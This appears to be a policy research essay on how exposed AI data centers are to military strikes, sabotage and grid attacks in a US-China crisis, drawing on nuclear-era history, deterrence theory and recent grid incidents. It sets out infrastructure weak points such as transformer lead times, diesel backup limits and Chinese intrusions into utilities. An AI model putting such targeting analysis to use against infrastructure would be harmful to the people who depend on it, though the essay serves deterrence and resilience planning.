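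If A's armed forces used AI to choose targets, plan air raids and run cyberattacks, and B destroyed the data centers it ran in, A's military response would be slower and less accurate. But A could keep copies of its models on servers at its bases and plan much of its retaliation in advance. B could count on halving A's response only if A had neglected such precautions.

Ellsberg warned that unprotected American nuclear missiles in Europe would probably not survive a Soviet first strike, but would make an American first strike more damaging. Both sides would then have more reason to strike first. A military that relied on a few enormous data centers could create the same problem, because it would be powerful but would lose that power if an enemy attacked them.

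Surprise can also reduce the damage from retaliation, even if neither side uses AI militarily. The side that strikes first hits data centers that are operating normally. By the time the other side responds, the first attacker may have put its air defenses on alert, posted guards and disconnected its cooling controls from the internet.

Cyberattacks and sabotage are especially sensitive to timing because they require access. A's hackers might spend years getting into the software that controls B's data centers. Once fighting starts, B will look for intruders, cut foreign connections and arrest suspected agents, so hackers who wait may lose their access. This is the most plausible reason for retaliation to depend on who moves first, since it can happen even if both sides have designed their forces well. But cyberattacks usually do less lasting damage than missiles, so there is less to gain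 by going first.

It is not publicly known how much American or Chinese retaliation depends on AI infrastructure. Even a large advantage from striking first could make both sides more careful about entering a war. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) finds in a formal model that an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons dramatically reduces the probability of conventional war. An incentive to strike data centers first might have the same effect, but only if leaders understood the danger before a crisis began.

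### Fear of a worse peace

A preventive strike requires no sign that an attack is coming. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that because war harms both sides, there should always be some peaceful deal that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they may not reach it is a commitment problem, meaning that a state can't bind itself to keep a promise that will later be against its interests. A rising state may offer not to exploit its future strength, but no higher authority can hold it to that offer. Its rival may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

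According to Fearon, the declining state may fight because it expects to have to accept much worse terms later, even if it doesn't fear a future attack. The two sides can understand each other's aims perfectly and still go to war.

Suppose B leads in AI, and A is developing long-range drones or hacking tools that will soon be able to disable most of B's data centers. Even if A never intends to use them, once it has them it could demand that B share its best models or lift its export controls on chips. B might prefer to destroy the drone factories, or the computers used to develop the hacking tools, before A can make such demands.

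Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. In his model, the winner takes everything in dispute, fighting destroys a fraction d of it, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

Suppose war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, and B, the more exposed power, would have a 60% chance of winning today. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8, or 48% of the stakes, to B. If B's chance is about to fall to 30%, its rival A will later be able to get 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, by fighting, and will demand at least that much in any deal. B would be left with 44%, so it does better to fight now. If B's chance will fall only to 40%, a later deal leaves it with 52%, so it should wait. B breaks even if its chance falls by 25 percentage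 points.

If war would destroy half or more of the stakes, no shift in power is large enough to justify it, because a chance of winning can't rise by more than 100 percentage points. This gives nuclear powers a strong reason to tolerate growing exposure. A limited strike on drone factories would do much less damage than the all-out war in Powell's model, but it would also settle much less, because A could rebuild the factories. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) make a related criticism, arguing that commitment-problem theories don't meet the historian Geoffrey Blainey's requirement that an explanation of why wars begin should also explain why they end.

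Powell also shows that preemption and prevention have a common cause, a sudden shift in power. A state that decides not to strike first creates such a shift by giving its rival the chance to do so. In the example where a first strike halves retaliation, B's share is 30 points lower if A strikes first than if B does.

Analysts disagree about how likely this is to cause a war over AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash think preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. That lends some support to the worry that an exposed leader might strike first, although a state can want to keep a monopoly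 even if its data centers are safe.

### What the exposed side could do instead

Waiting is often a better choice than it seems. In the example where half of the retaliation survives and C = 100, if B thinks there is a 10% chance that A will attack, waiting gives B an average payoff of about 47 points, while striking first gives it −44. B can also try to reduce the chance of an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favor making American AI infrastructure more resilient, but construction takes time, and B may need something that works sooner.

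**Punishment in other domains** can work without new construction. B could bomb A's ports or air bases, seize its overseas assets, or cut off its trade. In the example, A gains about 34 points from an unprovoked strike, so an expected punishment of more than 34 points should remove the temptation. Mazarr recommends being able to retaliate "across a wide range of tools", and argues that guaranteed retaliation, not the threat of preemption, kept the nuclear peace during the Cold War. The threat of punishment is much weaker against sabotage that B can't trace.

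Bargaining could reduce the motive for striking first. Fearon points out that a rising state may do better to give up some of its new strength than to provoke a preventive war. A could, for example, keep its drones out of range of B's data centers. Schelling compares the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and put separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Likewise, a state can gain by paying for its rival's warning system or by visibly limiting its own ability to launch a surprise attack. For AI, a cheap first step might be a hotline for reporting data center accidents, so that neither government mistakes a fire for sabotage.

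The difficulty of verification limits what such deals can achieve. B can use satellites to check where A bases its drones, but it can't tell whether A has deleted its hacking tools. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, but concedes that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

Slowing down could help if A's main reason to attack is fear of B's lead. Suppose B lets its peacetime share fall from 60% to 55%, and the outcomes of a war stay the same. With C = 100, this is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of an attack from 10% to below about 6.5%. But B's data centers would be just as exposed, and A might suspect that B was continuing in secret. B would also risk losing the race. B would lose less from a slowdown that A matched and could verify, but this would require the same trust and inspection as any other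 bargain.

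## Earlier cases of lopsided vulnerability

No two AI powers have fought each other, so the best evidence on how states behave when one is much easier to hit than the other comes from air bases and nuclear programs. Air bases, like data centers, pack expensive equipment into a few fixed places. Rivals fear what a nuclear program will produce, as they do with AI projects.

### American bombers in the 1950s

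In the early 1950s the United States relied mainly on medium bombers to attack the Soviet Union in a nuclear war. These planes could only hit targets within about 1,750 nautical miles of their bases, so the Air Force planned to send nearly all of them to overseas bases in places such as Britain and French Morocco once war began. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), a RAND study for the Air Force, examined whether the bombers would survive there long enough to be useful.

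Forward bases saved a great deal of money, because using tanker aircraft to extend a bomber's reach to 5,200 nautical miles cost about ten times as much as operating it at 1,750. But Soviet light bombers could reach a third of the planned overseas operating bases, and medium bombers could reach the rest. Most of the bases were near the sea, where radar gave little warning, and a small number of atomic bombs could have destroyed most of the planes on them. A surprise attack with 120 bombs could also have destroyed 75% to 85% of the medium bombers based in the United States. With adequate warning, the loss would have been below 20%, because most of the planes could have taken off in time.

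RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) explains that a large but unprotected American force was dangerous as well as wasteful, because it would "invite" a Soviet attack if the Soviet Union could win only by striking first. Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) compares the worst case, which is the situation Schelling feared, to a gun duel in a Western. Each side can destroy the other's forces, and only the side that shoots first can expect to survive.

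The 1954 study recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and landing them at overseas bases near the enemy only to refuel, for two or three hours at a time. Refueling them entirely in the air would have made a bombing campaign more than three times as expensive. The Air Force was already moving in the direction the study recommended, and Wohlstetter later wrote that it had recalled many bombers early in the decade. RAND's 1956 study estimated that a wider program of warning systems, faster takeoffs, shelters and spare airfields would cost about 5% of planned spending on the bomber force and its defense. Wohlstetter still considered the overseas bases "indispensable" because they had many other uses, according to his clarification in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*.

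The study's way of counting costs applies well to data centers. One package of defenses for the overseas bases raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30% but lowered the cost of each bomber that survived an attack by 35%, which implies the surviving share doubled. A company building data centers in peacetime naturally looks at the cost per chip installed, but a government worried about war should look at the cost per chip that survives an attack.

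Wohlstetter warned that spreading bombers over more bases would help only until the Soviet Union built more weapons. A squadron of heavy bombers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and a $16 million missile might destroy it. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one. The warning also applies to AI campuses, which can cost tens of billions of dollars each, so the ratio may be worse for the defender today.

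The 1954 study also found that many damaged bombers would need only a few new parts, such as control surfaces and bomb-bay doors. Bases didn't stock these parts because they rarely wore out, and the shortage could have grounded planes for weeks or months. A shortage of replacement transformers or cooling equipment could similarly keep a data center offline even if its chips are intact.

The most effective remedy of the 1950s doesn't work for data centers. Bombers can take off when radar detects an attack, but operators can't move racks of chips in time. They can move the work to other sites, but only if those sites have spare capacity. A refueling base can stand empty most of the time, whereas a commercial data center has to run almost constantly to earn back its cost.

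### Egypt's airfields in 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into Sinai, expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Egypt's combat aircraft stood in the open on their airfields, and Israel's were crowded onto a few bases within easy reach of Egyptian bombers. Because either air force could lose heavily to a surprise attack, Israel had a strong incentive to strike first.

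On June 5, Israel sent almost its entire combat air force against the Egyptian airfields after the dawn patrols had landed. The pilots cratered the runways to trap the planes on the ground, then destroyed the planes. By the end of the day Egypt had lost around 300 aircraft, most of its air force, and Israeli ground troops could advance with little risk of air attack.

Egypt had parked its planes in the open for years, but Israel attacked its airfields in 1967, during a crisis in which Israeli leaders already expected war. The planes' exposure doesn't fully explain the attack, but it made the decision easier and the result more lopsided. Egypt later built concrete shelters and a dense network of antiaircraft missiles, which would have made a similar attack much harder in the 1973 war.

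A data center is at least as vulnerable as a parked aircraft, and it cannot be moved. But destroying Egypt's parked aircraft in 1967 gave Israel command of the air within hours, which decided the ground war. Destroying commercial data centers would bring no comparable advantage unless the enemy's armed forces depended on them to fight. China might also recover more slowly than Egypt did, because the Soviet Union soon replaced many of Egypt's lost planes, while China has no ally that could resupply it with advanced chips.

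### Why Washington did not bomb China's nuclear program

The United States had a far larger advantage over China in the early 1960s than Israel had over Egypt. American bombers could reach China's nuclear sites, and China had no weapon that could reach the United States. President Kennedy was also alarmed. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the decade. Yet the United States let China test a bomb in October 1964.

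Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that the planning was serious. In July 1963 a Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a plan to attack the sites with conventional bombs. The plan they finished in December needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack instead. Kennedy's envoy raised the idea of joint action with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, without success. American and Taiwanese officials discussed a commando raid, and Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, without being shot down.

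Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the main case against a strike. In 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, and that China would have to be careful, because it would remain within reach of American forces while the United States stayed out of reach of China's. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his view that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry".

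In April 1964 he judged that the strike would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with stronger air defenses. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia, and much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack. The United States also might not know where all the important sites were.

On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. They left open the possibility of striking if war broke out for other reasons, and of approaching Moscow again. The Soviet ambassador showed no interest.

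The exposure gap made a strike possible, but it also made one seem less necessary, because a state that its rival can barely touch has less to fear from that rival's new weapon. This is a problem for the argument that low exposure tempts a state to attack. President Johnson also had other reasons for restraint. He wanted to avoid war with China while the conflict in Vietnam was growing, and an election was weeks away. Burr and Richelson say nobody can know what Kennedy would have done.

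Robert Johnson was right to worry about American intelligence on China's nuclear program. Analysts expected China to use plutonium from a reactor they believed was at Baotou, and Johnson thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou might never be finished. Lanzhou had produced highly enriched uranium by January 1964, and the first bomb used uranium. A sabotage raid on Baotou alone, which Johnson considered one of the more feasible options, would have left Lanzhou running.

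An attacker today could find the largest data centers much more easily, but might still misjudge which of them mattered most to the rival's best AI project. The reassuring part of Johnson's argument is harder to apply, because he was judging a weapon that the United States already had in large numbers and understood. Today's asymmetry will not reassure someone who thinks the first state to build AGI could disarm its rivals, since they expect AGI to overturn that asymmetry.

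Restraint also had drawbacks. George Rathjens, an arms control official, thought Johnson had given too little weight to the chance that a strike would discourage other countries from seeking the bomb. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Burr and Richelson still conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good, because China proved to be a cautious nuclear power.

### The Soviet threat of 1969

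The Soviet Union, which had refused to help the United States stop China's nuclear program, later threatened to attack it. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and in August the Soviet Union hinted at action against China's nuclear sites. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Soviet leaders intended to attack. They did not attack, and the two governments opened border talks that autumn.

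Soviet forces were much stronger and much closer to China than American ones, but China had by then tested a hydrogen bomb. Moscow could not be sure of destroying every weapon, and even a successful strike might have led to a long war against the world's most populous country. If the threat helped persuade China to negotiate, it may have been more useful than a strike would have been. A state with a large advantage in reach could similarly threaten a rival's data centers during a dispute about something else. It would have to be careful, because a rival that took the threat seriously would start moving and protecting its compute.

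### Osirak and the growth of Iraq's program

Israel carried out its threat against Iraq in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Iraq could not respond in kind, and all the Israeli planes returned.

Many people regarded Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as proof that preventive strikes work. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, is less favorable. The attack led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons program. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, and the new program was very inefficient. Even so, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb ten years later.

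Before the raid, Iraq's nuclear effort had lacked direction and the reactor was poorly suited to weapons work, according to an article summarized in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that after the raid, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, the complex where the reactor stood. It suggests that the effort might have succeeded if Iraq had not provoked the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led forces bombed the complex again. The political scientist Scott Silverstone uses the term "preventive war paradox" for a successful operation that leaves the attacker less safe in the long run.

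There is strong evidence that the raid increased Iraq's commitment to building nuclear weapons. The raid's effect on when Iraq could have built a bomb is less clear, because Saddam might have started a weapons program anyway, and a working reactor would have given him another way to make one. Israel's 2007 bombing of a Syrian reactor may not have had the same effect on Syria's commitment. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, although civil war broke out four years later.

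A strike on data centers would probably increase the victim's commitment to AI less than the Osirak raid increased Iraq's commitment to nuclear weapons, because the United States and China are already spending enormous sums on AI. The bigger change might be the government taking over AI development from private companies.

Hiding the new effort would be much harder than it was for Iraq. A secret weapons program can achieve a great deal with a few buildings and several thousand people, but a replacement for a large AI campus would soon be visible in satellite images.

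### From Natanz to Fordow

Iran put the main halls of its enrichment plant at Natanz several meters underground. It built a second plant, Fordow, deep inside a mountain near the city of Qom, which Western governments revealed in 2009. In exchange for the added protection, Iran accepted a much smaller plant. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while Iran had planned for about 50,000 at Natanz.

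When Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, it had no conventional bomb that could reliably reach the halls at Fordow. The United States had very large bombs that could, and on June 22 its B-2 bombers dropped fourteen of them on Fordow and Natanz. Fordow had therefore been far less exposed to Israel than to the United States, and its depth gave Israel a reason to bring in a stronger partner.

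Estimates of the damage to the program varied. In a preliminary assessment that leaked within days, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a delay of a few months. In July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, and afterwards international inspectors could no longer confirm where it was. A country that keeps such a stockpile has already done much of the enrichment work, even if its centrifuges are gone.

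In *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, Chellaney (2025) argued a few days into the bombing that the strikes might make an Iranian bomb inevitable. The lack of inspections makes that prediction difficult to check. The strikes did not end the conflict, since Iran was hitting American data centers in the Gulf nine months later.

A copy of a model's weights is the closest AI equivalent to Iran's uranium, and it is even easier to hide. But a model falls behind within months and chips lose much of their value within a few years, whereas uranium stays useful indefinitely. A state that stores chips in a tunnel to wait for a better moment therefore loses ground. It also can't easily run them there, because a large AI data center has to power and cool hundreds of megawatts of equipment, while Fordow's centrifuges needed a few megawatts at most.

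Neither Iraq in 1981 nor China in the 1960s attacked first to save its nuclear sites, although both had good reason to fear for them. The United States protected its exposed bombers instead of striking first. Among these cases, only Israel in 1967 fits the argument that fear for one's own forces leads to a first strike, and the aircraft it feared losing were weapons it needed to fight at all.

### When states attack nuclear programs

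Famous cases can mislead because people remember strikes better than the plans that leaders rejected. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) tries to correct for this by including every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so. It uses statistical models to look for what made states more likely to attack or consider attacking.

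The perceived threat mattered most. States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or become aggressive in other ways. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no evidence that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back. A history of violent conflict between the two states was a strong predictor. According to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replications, a team reran the analysis in 2020 and got the same estimate for the effect of past conflict. The team used the original data and code, so the rerun confirms the calculation but doesn't test how Fuhrmann and Kreps chose or classified the cases.

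There are also few cases. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts a little over a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials. Some of these attacks took place during wars that had begun for other reasons, when the attacker had already accepted most of the consequences.

These results suggest that the exposure gap matters less than the first premise of the case for striking, which is that the rival's AI is a serious threat. If American or Chinese leaders came to see the other side's AI the way Israeli leaders saw Iraq's reactor, the risk of losing some of their own data centers might not deter them from striking. In that case, reducing their fear would do more to prevent a strike than narrowing the gap.

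Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. Iraq could have hurt Israel in retaliation for the 1981 strike on its reactor, but without threatening Israel's existence, whereas the United States and China could each destroy the other's cities. The Soviet Union's decision not to attack China's nuclear facilities in 1969 is a better guide to that situation, though it is only one case.

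Past strikes also give little reason to expect lasting success. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, concludes that air strikes may halt a nuclear program temporarily but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. States with advanced nuclear skills are the most likely to respond by trying harder, and both leading AI powers have abundant equivalent skills in AI.

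## Dependence on the electric grid

An attacker can cut off a data center's electricity to stop it without destroying it, whereas stopping a rival's nuclear program usually required destroying reactors or centrifuges. Cutting the power may leave no proof of who did it, but it can also black out nearby homes and hospitals.

### From the power plant to the chip

Transformers raise the voltage at the power plant so that long lines waste less energy as heat, then lower it at the data center's substation. The largest weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers build them to order.

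The site's batteries take over almost instantly if the grid voltage drops. They only have to last through a brief disturbance or until a backup generator starts, according to *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. The cooling system needs backup as well.

Diesel generators can power a site for hours or days, but running them for weeks is much harder. Generators burn roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a one-gigawatt campus running entirely on diesel would need about 6 million liters a day, or around 180 tanker trucks. In a regional blackout, hospitals and water utilities would need diesel too.

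Some AI sites have less backup power than ordinary data centers. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had left out generators and battery systems for the AI chips at its Fairwater site in Atlanta because the local grid was reliable enough. Leaving them out saves money and is sensible if the main danger is a storm, but it is riskier if someone might attack the grid.

The risk of a power outage is easier to accept for training than for serving customers. Developers can resume training from a saved copy of the weights, so a ten-hour outage might delay a run by only eleven or twelve hours. Customers of a finished model notice a failure within seconds, unless the operator can send their requests to a site with spare chips. A long outage at the site of a very large training run is harder to work around, however, because few other sites could take over the run.

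### Many sites, one disturbance

On July 10, 2024, a piece of equipment failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. The grid's protective equipment worked properly, but about 1,500 megawatts of data center demand disappeared from the grid at once. According to NERC, the data centers' own controls had switched them to backup power, and the utility had not disconnected any of them. Most of the demand stayed off the grid for hours. In *Data Center Event*, Bauer (2025) counted about 60 separate data center connections at 25 to 30 substations, none of which dropped more than 85 megawatts.

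A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, reports that another line failure led data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts to disconnect from the grid. That was nearly 4% of the total demand PJM was serving. When the first group disconnected, the voltage rose, and a second group disconnected in response. Operators brought the balance of supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes.

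The data centers moved to backup power in both cases, so neither event is evidence that one fault can shut down a region's AI compute. Many of the buildings probably held ordinary cloud servers anyway. But the events show that sites that look dispersed on a map can all react to the same fault. In a longer outage, their operators would also compete for the same diesel. The number of independent power connections is therefore a better measure of dispersal than the number of buildings.

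The data centers can also endanger the grid. When a large amount of demand suddenly drops, voltage and frequency rise, which PJM warns can damage equipment or cause further disturbances. The American Public Power Association reports that two such drops in 2025 exceeded 1,000 megawatts. Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, had contracts for 40 gigawatts of data center power by December 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. Developers may never use all of it, but it is more than ten times the demand that disappeared in July 2026.

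Regulators are responding slowly. Six days before the 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write the first enforceable standards for data centers and similar loads by the end of the year. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent the commission separate proposals in November. PJM does not expect the rules on staying connected through a disturbance until 2027.

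### How much slack the American grid has

NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) finds that 13 of the 23 areas it covers, which include Canada and part of Mexico, may run short of electricity over the next ten years. Utility Dive reports that NERC expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 gigawatts, or 24%, in that time, mostly because of data centers.

The near-term outlook is better. NERC's *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) counted more than 58 gigawatts of new supply in a year, against 11 gigawatts of growth in peak demand, and judged supply adequate in every area under normal summer conditions. Grid Strategies, a consultancy, argues in its critique, *Review of NERC's 2026 Summer Reliability Assessment*, that the outlook is better still, because every region exceeds its reserve target by at least 5% if one counts imports, emergency procedures and plants that will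 probably connect in time. Shortages remain a greater risk in winter. Walton (2026) reports in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* that limits on gas pipelines and transmission lines could cause them in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England during extreme weather.

None of these figures measures exposure to an attack. NERC's long-term assessment leaves out cyber and physical security and assumes that equipment will be available as often as in the past. Reserves can make up for a distant power plant that an enemy disables, but they can't supply a campus that has lost its own substation.

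A power shortage could also take data centers off the grid even if nothing near them is damaged. Skinner explains in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* that grid operators can seek emergency federal authority to order large customers onto their backup generators as a last resort. A government choosing between heating homes and training models would probably heat the homes, at least in peacetime.

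### How long repairs take

Transformers are the slowest part to replace. In a mid-2025 survey cited in POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid. By May 2026, some high-capacity units took as long as four years to deliver, according to pv magazine (2026). One broker told POWER Magazine that there was no real shortage and he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the drawings. He has an interest in saying so, but he may be right that utilities' purchasing rules exclude some suppliers. Several new American factories should help, including a Siemens Energy plant due to start production in early 2027 and a larger Hitachi Energy plant due by 2028.

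The example below uses mostly invented numbers to show how much depends on spare equipment. A country has 100 units of compute, 5 of them on one campus.

| Event | Units lost | Time | Unit-months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional blackout that outlasts backup power | 20 | 5 days | about 3 |
| Campus loses its main transformers, spares available | 5 | 2 months | 10 |
| Campus loses its main transformers, no spares | 5 | 30 months | 150 |
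| Missiles destroy the campus | 5 | 18 months | 90 |

The 30-month figure is based on the average wait for transformers in 2025. Without spares, losing the transformers would mean losing more computing time than if the whole campus were lost. This assumes that transformers could be found for a new campus, which might take just as long. In practice, a government would probably not wait for a new order, since it could take transformers from unfinished projects, which are plentiful during a construction boom. Storing a few compatible spares would be a cheap way to reduce exposure.

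### Ukraine's experience

Ukraine has the most wartime experience of repairing a modern grid. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and restored it by hand within about six hours. A second cyberattack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for roughly an hour.

Missiles and drones did far more damage. Russia began a sustained campaign against the grid in October 2022. On November 23, strikes cut off every nuclear plant under Ukrainian control and blacked out most of the country, but operators reconnected the plants within about two days. In the spring of 2024, Russia concentrated on power plants and took out about 9 gigawatts of capacity, half of Ukraine's peak demand the previous winter. Blackouts lasting hours a day followed that summer. Crews can often route power around a damaged substation, but a wrecked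 power plant may take years to rebuild.

Ukraine had advantages that the United States might lack. It had more generating capacity than it needed when the war began, its engineers connected its grid to the rest of Europe's within weeks of the invasion, and foreign governments donated transformers and generators. No neighbor could supply the United States on a comparable scale. On the other hand, Russia needed years of heavy bombardment to do this much damage to a country next door, and the Ukrainian grid still works. A few acts of sabotage would be unlikely to keep a large American region dark for months.

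Russia's campaign against Ukraine's electric grid did not make Ukraine surrender. Ukraine struck back at Russian refineries and power stations, and in 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for senior Russian commanders over the attacks.

### Chinese access to American utilities

In February 2024, American officials announced that a Chinese state hacking group they call Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transportation and water organizations in the United States. In the announcement, published by the TSA (2024), the transportation security agency, they said the evidence strongly suggests that China is preparing destructive attacks for use in a major crisis or conflict. CISA (2024), the civilian cyber defense agency, gave the same assessment the following month. CISA's director at the time said that what investigators had found was probably "the tip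 of the iceberg".

Volt Typhoon is hard to find because it works through legitimate software already on its victims' systems. It stayed inside the network of a small public utility in Massachusetts for 300 days and stole information about the utility's control systems, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that Dragos, the security firm that investigated that case, says the group kept attacking American utilities through 2025 and that some of the breaches may never be discovered.

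American countermeasures have not ended the campaign. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation that, according to unnamed sources, affected utilities and Energy Department facilities. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that hundreds of infrastructure networks were infiltrated. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the authorities disrupted a China-backed campaign against power companies and the Energy Department.

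The Volt Typhoon intrusions are good evidence of Chinese access and hostile planning, but weaker evidence that China could keep the power off for long. Breaking into a utility's office network doesn't give an intruder control of its equipment, and nobody has publicly tied Volt Typhoon to a blackout. There is also no public evidence that it has singled out AI data centers. Joseph Lin, who runs a cyber company, told a congressional commission that the most likely aim in a crisis is "selective paralysis", meaning enough disruption to slow American forces and raise the cost of defending Taiwan. In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, Lin (2026) also quotes the 2026 American threat assessment, which expects Chinese cyberattacks in a Taiwan war to cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to transportation. The same access could still be used against AI, since a data center uses the same grid as a nearby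 port.

It is not publicly known whether the United States has access to the Chinese grid, but it has probably tried to gain it.

### Comparing the two grids

China has more spare generating capacity than the United States. In July 2025, its peak demand passed 1,500 gigawatts for the first time, while its installed capacity was about 3,650 gigawatts. Roughly 1,670 gigawatts of that was wind and solar, which can't be relied on at any given hour, but the remaining plants could supply about 30% more than the peak if all of them ran. For the summer of 2026, NERC put the comparable margin at 14% in New England and 27% in the Northwest, though it also counts the wind and solar output it expects at the peak. Shortages are still possible in China. During a drought in 2022, the province of Sichuan closed factories for days to save electricity for homes.

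China can also replace equipment more easily than the United States can. FPRI estimates that China produces over 70% of the world's transformer steel, while the United States has only two plants able to make the large transformers that defense-critical data centers need. Beijing could slow American repairs by restricting exports, and Washington has no similar way to slow Chinese repairs.

State Grid, a government company, serves most of China and can move crews and ration power on orders from Beijing. FPRI says it guarantees uninterrupted power to military computing centers, but no grid operator can promise that in a war. A separate provincial company, not State Grid, serves western Inner Mongolia, where the Ulanqab and Horinger sites are. The United States has thousands of separate utilities, which makes repairs harder to coordinate, but an intruder who gets into one hasn't necessarily got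 into the next. Small utilities, like the one in Massachusetts, can't afford much security.

Much of China's coal, wind and sunshine is in the north and west, while most of its people and industry are near the coast. The longest power line connecting them runs about 3,300 kilometers and can carry 12 gigawatts. Data centers on the coast depend partly on such lines. Chinese companies avoid this dependence by building near power plants in places like Ulanqab. American developers do something similar in Texas, but northern Virginia imports much of its power from other parts of PJM's territory.

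The United States is probably more exposed through its grid than China is, mainly because it would need longer to replace damaged equipment and because Chinese hackers are known to be inside some of its utilities. The gap in conventional missiles runs the other way. The grid comparison is tentative because little is public about weaknesses in China's grid or American access to it.

### Power plants on site

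More developers now build their own power plants, usually because the grid can't connect them soon enough. xAI, for example, brought in gas turbines to run its data centers in Memphis. A site with its own plant can keep running through a regional blackout and doesn't depend on the local utility's security.

Most gas-fired power plants store little or no fuel on site, so they stop soon after pipeline deliveries do. The gas and electricity systems can also fail together. During a freeze in Texas in February 2021, gas production fell and power plants ran short of fuel. Blackouts then cut power to gas equipment, which reduced the gas supply further.

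Turbines for on-site generation are another bottleneck. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most of the large ones, and by late 2025 their order backlogs stretched toward the end of the decade. A site that lost its turbines might wait as long for replacements as one that lost its transformers, and a site with its own turbines still needs transformers. Replacing the grid with an on-site plant mostly moves the weak point to the plant. On-site generation therefore protects best when the site keeps its grid connection, because an attacker then has to cut off both.

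### What this does to deterrence

Attacks on the grid are tempting because the attacker can deny them and sometimes undo them. A government whose hackers have switched off a substation can let the power return if the other side backs down, which is impossible after a missile strike. Such an attack is therefore low on MAIM's escalation ladder. But the target loses little computing time in a short outage (see the first row of the table). To cause months of delay, an attacker has to destroy equipment, and that kind of attack cannot be reversed or easily mistaken for an accident.

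An attacker's ability to deny responsibility also has limits. RTO Insider's *Volt Typhoon* (2026) mentions a December 2025 cyberattack on Poland's grid among Dragos's concerns. Investigators disagreed about which Russian group was responsible, but few doubted that the attackers were Russian. A government that loses power during a crisis with China is unlikely to wait for proof that would hold up in court before it responds.

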